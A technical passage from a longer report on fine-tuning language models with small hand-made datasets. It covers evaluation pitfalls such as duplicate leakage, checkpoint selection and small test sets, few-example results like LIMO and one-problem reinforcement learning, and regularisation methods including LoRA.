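The narrow model did far worse than the mixed model on the open-ended tasks, even though it finished training with a lower validation loss (0.289 versus about 0.59).

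This is because each model's validation examples resembled its own training set. A loss of 0.289 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 0.75 (e^−0.289), and a loss of 0.59 means about 0.55. But these probabilities depend on both how predictable the text is and how good the model is.

Suppose a fully specified task tells the model what to name its variables, while an open-ended task leaves the names to the programmer. If four names are equally natural, even a perfect model can give the programmer's choice a probability of only 0.25, which gives that token a loss of 1.39. If 10 of the 50 tokens in the open-ended program involve such a choice and the model is certain of the other 40, its average loss is 10 × 1.39 / 50, or about 0.28. Its loss on the fully specified program would be zero. A perfect model could therefore have about the same loss on open-ended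 programs as the narrow model had on its much more predictable ones.

To compare the two models fairly, a developer would have to compute both losses on the same examples, preferably one kind of task at a time. Even then, the losses might not show which model writes better programs, because on HumanEval, perplexity on a fixed set of solutions more than doubled while the model solved more problems.

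### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

Two of the FORM tests count a program as passed if it runs. Chargeishvili also checked what the programs computed, by having FORM subtract each result from the reference answer and checking whether the difference was zero. This accepts a correct answer that is written differently, such as b·b for b².

One instruction asked for a FORM loop that adds up the powers of x. The mixed model wrote a loop from 1 to 5 that looks right to anyone who knows Python, and it ran without an error but returned x⁵. In FORM, assigning a new value to an expression inside such a loop discards the old value unless a sorting command comes between the passes, and the model left that command out. It had learned FORM's loop syntax but still accumulated values the way other languages do.

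On the tutorial tasks, 41 of which had an answer that could be checked this way, the difference between running and working was large for almost every model:

| Model | Programs that ran (of 44) | Correct programs (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow FORM model | 10 | 4 |
| Mixed FORM model | 19 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3, 756 billion weights | 24 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, 756 billion weights | 14 | 9 |
| Gemma 4, 33 billion weights | 5 | 5 |

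The mixed model's lead over the narrow one shrinks from nine programs to two. GLM-5.3 wrote by far the most programs that ran, but GLM-5.2 wrote one more correct program.

Strict checking can also reject reasonable programs. On the open-ended instructions, the mixed model's score fell from 83.0% to 18.0%. Chargeishvili checked the tasks by hand and found that many instructions did not determine the answer. For one task, the reference program multiplies the result by a symbol that the instruction never mentions. The 18.0% therefore understates how often the model's program was reasonable. It is still well above the 5.6% that the best larger models scored, although Chargeishvili suspects that the mixed model had learned some arbitrary conventions of the pipeline that produced both its training data and the reference answers.

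### Scores fall on less familiar problems

The split between familiar and unfamiliar tests predates the FORM study. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) chained GSM8K questions in pairs to make 1,200 new problems, so that the answer to one question became a number in the next. In one pair, the model must work out how many of the world's 27 remaining unicorns are Scottish females. The answer, 6, becomes the size of a locker in the second question.

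If a model solves a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second ones when it gets them separately, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Most models solved fewer, and the gap was largest for the smaller and cheaper ones. The models overlooked details in the first question when a second one followed it, or solved the first and then got the second wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, on the ordinary GSM8K training problems and tested it after 50, 100 and 400 training steps. Its score on ordinary problems kept rising up to 400 steps, but its score on chained problems rose until 100 steps and was lower at 400. This happened whether the training solutions were written by humans or generated by the model itself. Anyone who tested only on GSM8K would have kept the 400-step model, even though the 100-step model was better at chained problems.

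In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) later found that training on chains of problems closes much of the gap. Their 3-billion-weight model initially solved 82.8% of single GSM8K problems. At that rate it should have solved about 68.5% of two-problem chains (0.828²), but it solved 35.1%. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. Training on single problems raised the score on chains only to 39.4%. Including chains of two in the training data raised it to 56.2%, and including chains of up to five raised it to 58.5%. The researchers made the chains by joining problems they already had, so the gain required no new ones.

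The initial fine-tuning data may also have to contain some chains. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chained arithmetic exercises. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model on chains of three to five. In that setting, some chained examples seemed necessary for any such improvement.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer still have a gap, but a smaller one. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a two-step task when they could do both steps separately. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49% of the time and its reasoning model o4-mini 18%. For DeepSeek's models, the figure fell only from 41% to 31%. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) sorted the causes of failure in mathematical problems and found that the gap in combining steps was the largest cause for every model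 tested. The chained-problem result from 2024 has therefore held up, although the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

The same pattern appears in programming by example, where a system gets a few inputs and outputs and has to write a program that turns one into the other, as Excel does when a user shows it how to reformat a column. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, collected between 40 and 200 seed problems for each kind of task, had a language model write many similar ones, and used those for fine-tuning.

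On PROSE, a difficult public benchmark for text editing, a model with 7 billion weights solved 76% of the problems when the seeds were other PROSE problems and 59% when the seeds came from SyGuS, an easier collection. The test problems came from PROSE both times, so harder test problems can't easily explain the 17-point drop.

Li and Ellis also trained a model to draw pictures with programs of up to 12 lines and tested it on longer ones, where it solved only a handful. They then let the model attempt new problems without showing it the solutions, added the programs that worked to the seeds, and trained again. This roughly tripled the number of long drawing programs it solved, and raised the scores for text editing and list processing by about 16% of their previous level. The model still couldn't solve some problems because they were too different from anything it could already solve. A model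 trained on similar programs could solve them, so they weren't too hard for a model of that size.

These scores depend on allowing the models many attempts at each problem. Even on familiar problems, the models almost never wrote a correct program on the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds. Unfamiliar problems mostly took more. With enough attempts, a large drop in the success rate per attempt can produce only a small drop in the number of problems solved.

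More recent results point the same way, including the steep drop from two-step to three-step programs in Ma and Anand's grid experiments.

### Copies on both sides of the split

The reliability of a held-out score depends on how well the test examples are separated from the training examples. Developers often shuffle one collection and set part of it aside for testing, but if the collection contains copies, the same example can end up in both sets.

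Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, looked at seven public datasets for training models to recognise security flaws in code. The datasets hold 304,726 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs were repeats, and in BigVul, the "vulnerable" and "repaired" functions were identical in 94% of cases. Removing such entries left 100,745 pairs. Of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul, 69.8% also appeared in DiverseVul.

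If a random split puts 70% of the examples in the training set, as in this study, and a test function has one copy elsewhere in the collection, there is about a 70% chance that the model trained on that copy. With three copies, the chance that it trained on at least one is about 97% (1 − 0.3³).

After training on BigVul, UniXcoder had an accuracy of 0.776 on the held-out part of that dataset but only 0.519 on a separate, manually checked benchmark, where guessing gives 0.5. After training on a cleaned and combined dataset, it scored 0.584 on that dataset's held-out part and 0.767 on the separate benchmark. A developer who relied on the scores from random splits would have chosen the worst training set.

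Copies are only part of the reason. Many of BigVul's labels were wrong, and a model can learn patterns specific to a dataset without any copies. The cleaned dataset may also have had an advantage, because it and the separate benchmark came from the same seven sources and went through similar filters. A model can also succeed through superficial cues more easily on this yes-or-no task than when writing a function.

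The tutorial score may be slightly too high because the training data may contain near-copies of test programs. Chargeishvili wrote the FORM test sets before the training data and confirmed that no test instruction appeared word for word in training. But the 43 tutorial programs in the mixed set come from the same book as the 44 tutorial tasks, and some of the open-ended examples were based on programs in that book too. The exact-match check would miss a program copied with different variable names.

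### How one proof study looked for copying

A safer split keeps everything from one project, author or source file on the same side. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested on both kinds of split in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. They fine-tuned small models to suggest the next step in proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel. One test set was a random sample of theorems from the whole project. Another, the "hard" set, came from three sections of the project that were absent from training.

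They report that their best system proved 89.0% of the random sample and 69.8% of the hard set. But their counts for the random sample, 811 theorems proved and 199 unsolved, give a rate of about 80%. For the hard set, the counts give 69%, close to the reported rate. So the real drop from the random sample to the hard set is probably nearer 11 points than 19.

Unfamiliarity may not have caused the drop. Sledgehammer, an automatic proof tool that works without the fine-tuned model, proved 39.5% of the random sample and 40.9% of the hard set, which suggests that the hard set isn't much harder in itself. But an earlier method that prompts GPT-4o without fine-tuning fell from 7.0% on the random sample to 3.3% on the hard set. The hard set might be more difficult for language models, or less familiar to them from pretraining.

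The seL4 proofs are public, so the test proofs may also have been in the models' pretraining data. To check, He and colleagues compared each generated proof with the human one using sequence similarity and Jaccard similarity. Sequence similarity measures how much of the two texts matches in the same order. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items the texts share divided by the number that appear in either, regardless of order. For example, if a human proof uses simp, wp and set_cap_valid_objs, and the generated one uses simp, wp and blast, they share two of four items, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5.

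Both measures were low, and lower for longer proofs. Among the proofs of one or two lines, where there are few ways to write a correct answer, 16.7% were identical to the human version. He and colleagues conclude that the system was finding new proofs instead of recalling old ones. Two proofs that they examined in detail support this. For one theorem about memory faults, the human proof is a single line relying on special-purpose lemmas, and the system found a 29-step proof that uses none of them.

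The check is good evidence against wholesale recitation but weaker evidence against overfitting, because it compares the system's output with the test answers, not the test theorems with the training theorems. The random split could have put one of two nearly identical theorems in the training set and the other in the test set, and a model that adapted the first proof to the second theorem would seem original when compared with the human answer. The system also builds its proofs by searching through as many as 128 suggestions at a time, which tends to produce unusual proofs whether or not the model memorised some of the steps. A better check would find the most similar training theorem for each test theorem and report the success rate at each level of similarity.

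### Weak tests and a favourite checkpoint

A test that checks too little will pass programs that merely resemble a solution. Li and Ellis measured this for text editing. Their largest model produced at least one correct program for 88% of the problems, but it also produced wrong programs that fit all the user's examples. When the system picked at random from the programs that fit, it was right on 82% of the problems. That difference is modest, but it was much larger in the FORM tutorial, where the test checked only whether a program ran.

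Developers can also distort a score by choosing which checkpoint to report. Checkpoints are versions of the model saved at regular intervals during training. In one LoRA run from the over-memorisation study, accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics problems was 71.3% after the first epoch and 67.9% after the ninth. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would have given the ninth epoch, because the validation problems resembled the training problems. Choosing by validation perplexity gave the second epoch, which scored 70.6%. A developer would have needed the test results to know to pick the first epoch and report 71.3%.

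Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates that score even when all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tests them on 40 problems. If their results were independent, the best of the ten would score about 41% on average, purely by chance. Real checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the bias is smaller but still upward.

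### What 40 problems can tell

Hand-written tests are often small, for the same reason that hand-crafted training sets are. Suppose that a fine-tuned model solves 12 of 40 held-out problems. The score is 30%, but another 40 problems of the same kind would probably have given a different one. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With p for the observed share, n for the number of problems, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

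[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 40, the middle of the interval is 0.348 / 1.096, or 0.318, and the margin is 0.150 / 1.096, or 0.137, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. If the base model solves 8 of the same 40 problems, or 20%, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether fine-tuning helped.

Sampling a hundred outputs per problem instead of one gives a more precise success rate for those 40 problems, but it doesn't solve this because there are still only 40 of them.

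Suppose a second fine-tuned model solves 18 of the 40, or 45%. Its interval, about 31% to 60%, overlaps with the first model's. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, and McNemar's test is a more sensitive comparison when both have attempted the same problems. It uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems.

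The result then depends on which problems each model solved. If the second model solved all 12 that the first one did and six more, the split is 6 to 0. A split that uneven happens by chance about 3% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the second model is better. If the second model instead solved eight problems that the first one missed, and missed two that the first one solved, the totals are the same but the split is 8 to 2. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 11% of the time. The two scores, 30% and 45%, are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell the cases apart.

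On 89 of the open-ended FORM tasks, the mixed model solved 16 and GLM-5.3 solved 5. If the two models were equally good, the probability of such an uneven split would be 0.7%. On the 41 tutorial tasks, GLM-5.2 solved nine and the mixed model solved six, and the corresponding probability is 37.5%. Chargeishvili concludes that the small tests can show that every model is far from solving them, but can't show that any model leads.

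A developer would need about 160 problems per model to distinguish a true correctness rate of 30% from one of 45% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold, if the two models attempted separate sets. Detecting a five-point difference would take well over a thousand problems per model. Using the same problems for both models usually reduces these numbers.

Even with a large test set, the confidence interval on held-out correctness leaves out variation between training runs, because it is calculated for one fixed model. For example, one of Ma and Anand's seven runs on their best dataset failed. A developer who trained once on each of two datasets might compare a good run with a bad one and attribute the difference to the data.

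## When is a small hand-made dataset enough?

Some of the best-known fine-tuning results of recent years used a thousand examples or fewer, and the models did well on problems quite unlike those in training. Whether this would also work for a new programming language depends mostly on what the base model could already do.

### A thousand examples of how to answer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts paired with good answers. They wrote 200 of the pairs themselves and selected most of the others from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The prompts varied widely, but the answers kept the tone of a helpful assistant.

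Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. The workers also tended to prefer the model's answers to those of another LLaMA model of the same size that was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples that included no conversations, and in six out of ten test chats it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. When they added 30 conversations and trained again, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

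"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. The paper's test suits the hypothesis because it measured whether people liked the answers and did not check whether any code in them compiled.

### A thousand worked solutions

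Competition mathematics is a harder test, since an answer is either right or wrong. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning and solution for each. They discarded questions that had formatting faults or that either of two smaller models could solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 from across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions.

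Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) were even more selective in *LIMO*, choosing 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. The solutions came from human experts and models. Both datasets are hand-made mainly in the sense that researchers chose the examples carefully, since people wrote only some of the solutions.

Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model that already followed instructions. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition, and MATH500 has 500 somewhat easier ones.

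| Study | Examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | MATH500 | 79.4% | 94.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 26.7% in one study and 16.5% in the other on the same 30 problems. Muennighoff and colleagues took its single most probable answer, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random attempts. This difference in method alone changed the score by about three problems, so the exact gains from fine-tuning aren't comparable, although both are much larger than three problems.

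Ye and colleagues got better results from 817 examples than from 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems. After training on the NuminaMath examples, their model scored 6.5% on AIME 2024, lower than before fine-tuning. Training on the 817 examples also raised accuracy on problems from a 2024 Chinese school competition from 27.3% to 75.4%, even though none of the examples was in Chinese.

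### Was the ability already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues think a small dataset can be enough when the model has already learned to reason in pretraining. Their model's pretraining text contained a great deal of reasoning, and in their view the 1,000 examples just activated that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim, describing the ability as latent in the pretrained weights. Ye and colleagues add that the examples must also show careful, thorough reasoning.

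If this is right, the facts in the examples should matter less than the way the examples work through a problem, and there is good evidence that they do. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the 1,000-example set correct, but training on them still improved the model. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, and the model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on the worst. Models trained on the two lowest levels wrote answers of a few hundred tokens, while those trained on the three highest wrote about 5,000. Much of what the models learned therefore seems to have been to work at length and check the result.

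A weaker base model should also gain less from the same examples. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples. It has the same design and size as the newer model, but its pretraining data had poorer mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer model, and about 60% on MATH500, against 94.8%. This fits the explanation, but it is only one pair of models, and the comparison uses final scores, so some of the gap is there because the newer model was already better before fine-tuning.

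The evidence on skills missing from pretraining comes from programming, where small datasets do teach something. Samaraweera and colleagues got a large gain on simple Ballerina problems, which is hard to explain as drawing out an existing ability to write Ballerina. But Qwen3-8B could presumably already solve most of those problems in Python. It needed to learn to write methods it knew in a new language, and perhaps a thousand examples are enough for that. It gained far less on contest problems, where the methods are also harder.

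### Where the curve flattens

For teaching style, adding examples stops helping very early. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA on sets of Stack Exchange answers, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest, and scores from a grading model did not improve. The kind of example mattered more than the number. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, all of which ask how to do something.

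In mathematics, Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on their 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on all 59,000. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the larger set scored 53.3% and the other 50.0%, a difference of one problem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the larger set, so the larger set could have a substantial advantage. On MATH500, the two models scored 92.8% and 93.0% respectively, with an interval of only a few points either way, so the extra examples seem to have made little difference there.

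The choice of examples strongly affected scores on the harder test, AIME 2024. A model fine-tuned on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool scored 36.7%. One fine-tuned on a set chosen only for variety of subject scored 26.7%, no better than the model before fine-tuning. So a thousand examples were enough when somebody could pick them from a pool many times larger that already had solutions. The author of a dataset for a niche language usually has no such pool, and has to write good examples without first seeing thousands of mediocre ones.

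Harder training problems also seem to help. Ye and colleagues trained separate models on 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME competitions, and the model trained on AIME problems scored best on AIME 2024, at 51.5%. Its training problems were also the closest to that test, so difficulty may not explain the whole gain, but the same model also did best on MATH500.

When the model has to learn the language itself, it needs more examples before its scores level off. In the FORM experiments, scores on open-ended tasks levelled off only after about 2,300 examples.

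A small dataset can be enough to teach a model one task and still make it worse at others. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs on a support task and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. Small datasets are usually trained on for many epochs, so people who build them should also test the model on other tasks.

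### Learning from a single problem

The most extreme result comes from reinforcement learning, where the model trains on many of its own attempts at each problem. *LIMR* (2025) reports that 1,389 well-chosen problems worked as well as the full set of 8,523. Two months later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

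The training problem asks how fast the wind must blow to put 32 pounds of pressure on a sail of four square feet. Almost all the difficulty is in the last step, taking the cube root of 2048. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is closer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already do every step up to the cube root, and it answered 12.7 in more than half its attempts.

Training a language model on a single problem about a sail raised its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9%. Accuracy on the sail problem reached its maximum within 100 steps, but the test scores kept improving. After about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning about the sail became multilingual gibberish surrounding the correct calculation, while its answers to new problems stayed readable and accurate.

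The model trained on far more text than "one example" suggests. Each step used 1,024 attempts, so by step 1,400 it had trained on about 1.4 million of its own solutions. These solutions varied and only the answer they were checked against stayed fixed, whereas supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution would repeat the same text every time.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and other numbers of problems. These are average scores over the same six tests, in percent:

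| Model | Before | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

The first two models specialise in mathematics, and training on one problem gave them 95% and 87% of the gain they got from all 1,209. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B got 65% of its gain from one problem and needed 16 to come close to the full set. The "already there" explanation predicts this pattern. The DeepSeek model fits it less well, because it had already learned from long worked solutions but got only 59% of its gain from one problem. Llama gained little however many problems it was trained on.

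The researchers picked each model's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which slightly inflates all the trained models' scores. This effect is far too small to explain a 17-point gain, but it could easily account for a one-point difference between training on one problem and training on 1,209.

### How much of the gain was format?

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B put its answer in the required box on 60% of MATH500 problems. Wang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding it for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. That added about 29 points on MATH500, and rewarding correct answers added another 7.4 points. They also replaced the sail problem's answer with 929725, which the model never produced, and MATH500 accuracy still rose from 36.0% to 64.4%.

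The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 73.4% before training on the sail problem and 74.6% after. Training on that one problem had mostly raised the base model to the level that the instruction-tuned version had already reached through ordinary instruction training.

Other researchers found that even random rewards can work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while real rewards improved it by 29.1. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

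One suggested cause is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds another cause, a mismatch in chat format. The official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so using different formats in training and testing can make a model look worse at the start than it is, which exaggerates the gain.

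*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses the concern that the model had already seen the training problems, but not the possibility that it already knew the test problems. The review also describes other explanations, including a side effect of the training algorithm that favours code-like solutions, and leaves the question open.

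The dispute also applies to the studies with 1,000 and 817 examples, which used Qwen2.5 models and reported MATH500 scores. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with their test questions, but they couldn't remove what the base model had seen in pretraining, so some of the ability their examples drew out may have been memory of the test. AIME 2025 is a cleaner check on single-problem training, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

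More than format improved. Correct rewards added 7.4 points, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also raised scores in physics, chemistry and biology. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure what a model can already do. It reports sharply different results from training models on meaningless strings of tokens with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The reward carried no information about correctness in either case, so the difference had to come from what the instruction brought out in the model.

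### When the test is far from the training set

How well fine-tuning generalizes also depends on the model's pretraining. Ye and colleagues' examples helped their model with problems in Chinese, and training on a geometry problem helped Wang and colleagues' model with school science questions. Both tests drew on skills the base models already had, though they look different from the training examples. Training on the narrow FORM dataset carried over poorly to open-ended tasks, probably because the model had little other knowledge of the language. When the base model has fewer relevant skills, the examples have to cover more of the variety in the test.

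Before writing any examples, a developer can get some idea of whether the base model already has the skill by sampling it many times on a few problems and running the checker. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts looks incapable at pass@1, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A small dataset might only need to make those rare successes common. If a hundred attempts produce nothing that runs, the model will have to learn the skill from the examples.

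*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a related result on reinforcement learning. Trained models beat their base models when each had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models scored higher when each had many. This suggests that training made existing solutions more frequent without adding many new ones.

### Niche languages with only the documentation

The strongest models of late 2026 can do a good deal in rare programming languages without any fine-tuning by the user. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduces MultiLangBench, in which a model builds a SQLite-compatible database engine in each of 20 languages. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average in October. COBOL and Fortran have less public code than Python but still appear in pretraining data,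 so the result shows more about scarce languages than about languages missing from that data.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) is closer to the unknown case. It tests models on writing short programs in deliberately strange languages, with each language's reference documentation in the prompt. One of these languages is Whitespace, whose only characters are the space, tab and line feed. The tasks are simple enough for a beginners' course, and models solve nearly all of them in Python or JavaScript.

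*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on such tasks. The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it by hand. As with Ballerina, the models knew the method and lacked only the notation, but these agents found a workaround on their own.

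For a real niche language, the best available comparison still favours fine-tuning. On fully specified FORM tasks, Chargeishvili's small fine-tuned models beat much larger ones that had a syntax guide. That comparison didn't include the leading proprietary models, which may well do better. Anyone with access to one could try it with the documentation before collecting a training set, using the hand-written examples as the held-out test set.

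## What can be done without adding training data?

A developer with 200 hand-written functions and no time to write more can still change how the model trains on them, or skip fine-tuning and put some of them in the prompt. Most of the training remedies limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point, which helps when the base model already has abilities worth preserving.

### Stopping early and learning slowly

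A developer can stop training early by scoring the model on validation examples after every epoch, ending the run when the score stops improving, and keeping the best version. A model usually learns general patterns first, so a well-timed stop should keep those patterns and avoid much of the memorisation.

It is hard to choose which score should decide when to stop training, because validation loss can start to rise while the model is still improving. *Switchcraft* (2026) trained a small classifier to decide which AI model should handle a request, and ended each run after three epochs without improvement (a "patience" of three). Validation loss was lowest after four or five epochs, but accuracy kept rising slowly for several more. Because the stopping rule tracked how well the system chose models, not the loss, the runs lasted 10 to 14 epochs.

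Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned language models to do household chores and simple science experiments in text-based games. They also found that success often kept rising after validation loss had started to increase, particularly on kinds of task missing from the training set. The team therefore trained for a fixed number of epochs instead of using validation loss to decide when to stop.

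For code, the obvious score is the pass rate, which the developer can measure after each epoch by sampling a few programs for each validation problem and running the checker. Some of those problems should differ from the training set, since Hosseini and colleagues' model kept improving on familiar problems after it had begun to get worse at chained ones.

Developers can also stop training early to prevent a model from reciting its training texts, but this can reduce accuracy. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples of tasks such as summarising news. The models memorised many examples in the first few epochs, often before their validation scores had peaked. The researchers therefore tried stopping once the models reproduced, on average,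 20% of the four- to six-token strings in their training texts. This cut the share of texts that the models could recite from about 18% to 8%, but left task performance nearly 8 points below its best. The researchers call that loss minimal, though a developer who wants working functions might disagree.

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Ten epochs on 200 examples in batches of eight take 250 steps, so a weight can move by about 0.025 in total at a rate of 0.0001, and by about 0.0025 at 0.00001. Lowering the rate is therefore a lot like training for fewer steps, and it slows all other learning as well as memorisation.

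### Weight decay, dropout and other penalties

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. *Switchcraft* used typical values, η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.01, so each step shrinks a weight by at most one part in two million. Over 250 steps, the total is about 0.01%, which is too little to prevent overfitting. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero, which moves them away from the pretrained values that the base model's knowledge depends on.

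Penalising distance from the pretrained weights makes more sense. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares a penalty of this kind with LoRA. LoRA also reduced over-adaptation, but it caused more forgetting on some tests, including one of common-sense questions. Combining the LoRA model's predictions with the pretrained model's raised its score on a conversation test slightly, from 5.83 to 5.99 out of 10.

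Dropout sets a random share of the model's internal signals to zero at each training step, so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Slack and Al Moubayed cite earlier work in which neither dropout nor weight decay was enough to stop large language models memorising.

The researchers had more success with changes to the loss. An existing method, Goldfish loss, ignores randomly chosen tokens, so the model never trains on a complete passage. Their own method penalises the model when it becomes much more confident about a short string than the base model was. Recitation fell to 6.1% with Goldfish loss and 5.5% with the new penalty. With either method, performance was about 5 points below its best. Both methods beat early stopping, but the models still did worse at their tasks than models that were free to memorise. The researchers haven't yet tested the penalty on writing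 code.

### Training fewer numbers with LoRA

Inside a language model, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and replaces it in the calculation with:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

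In a model with 8 billion weights, a layer typically has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so W contains 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or 16.8 million. With r = 16, A and B together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

Even such a small correction has room to memorise a dataset. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters (the A and B matrices) on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by storing them. The adapters on their small test model stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number.

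Suppose a hand-crafted dataset has 1,000 functions of 200 tokens each. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a model's loss on such data is usually around one bit per token, so memorising the dataset would take about 200,000 bits. At 2 bits per number, the correction to the single layer above could hold 262,000 bits. This capacity estimate is rough because Tan and colleagues measured only whole adapters, on models with at most 1.5 billion weights. But a full adapter on a large model can hold hundreds of times more than the correction to that one layer.

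The training objective also affects how much an adapter memorises. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 addition problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Both adapters reached about 94% accuracy on new problems. The adapter held about 193 bits of information specific to its training examples after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 57 after reinforcement learning.

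### Hiding part of the fine-tuning data

If LoRA does reduce overfitting, it is probably because the frozen weights preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *SimSCOOD* (Hajipour, Yu et al., 2024) tested how much this helps with code that is missing from the fine-tuning set.

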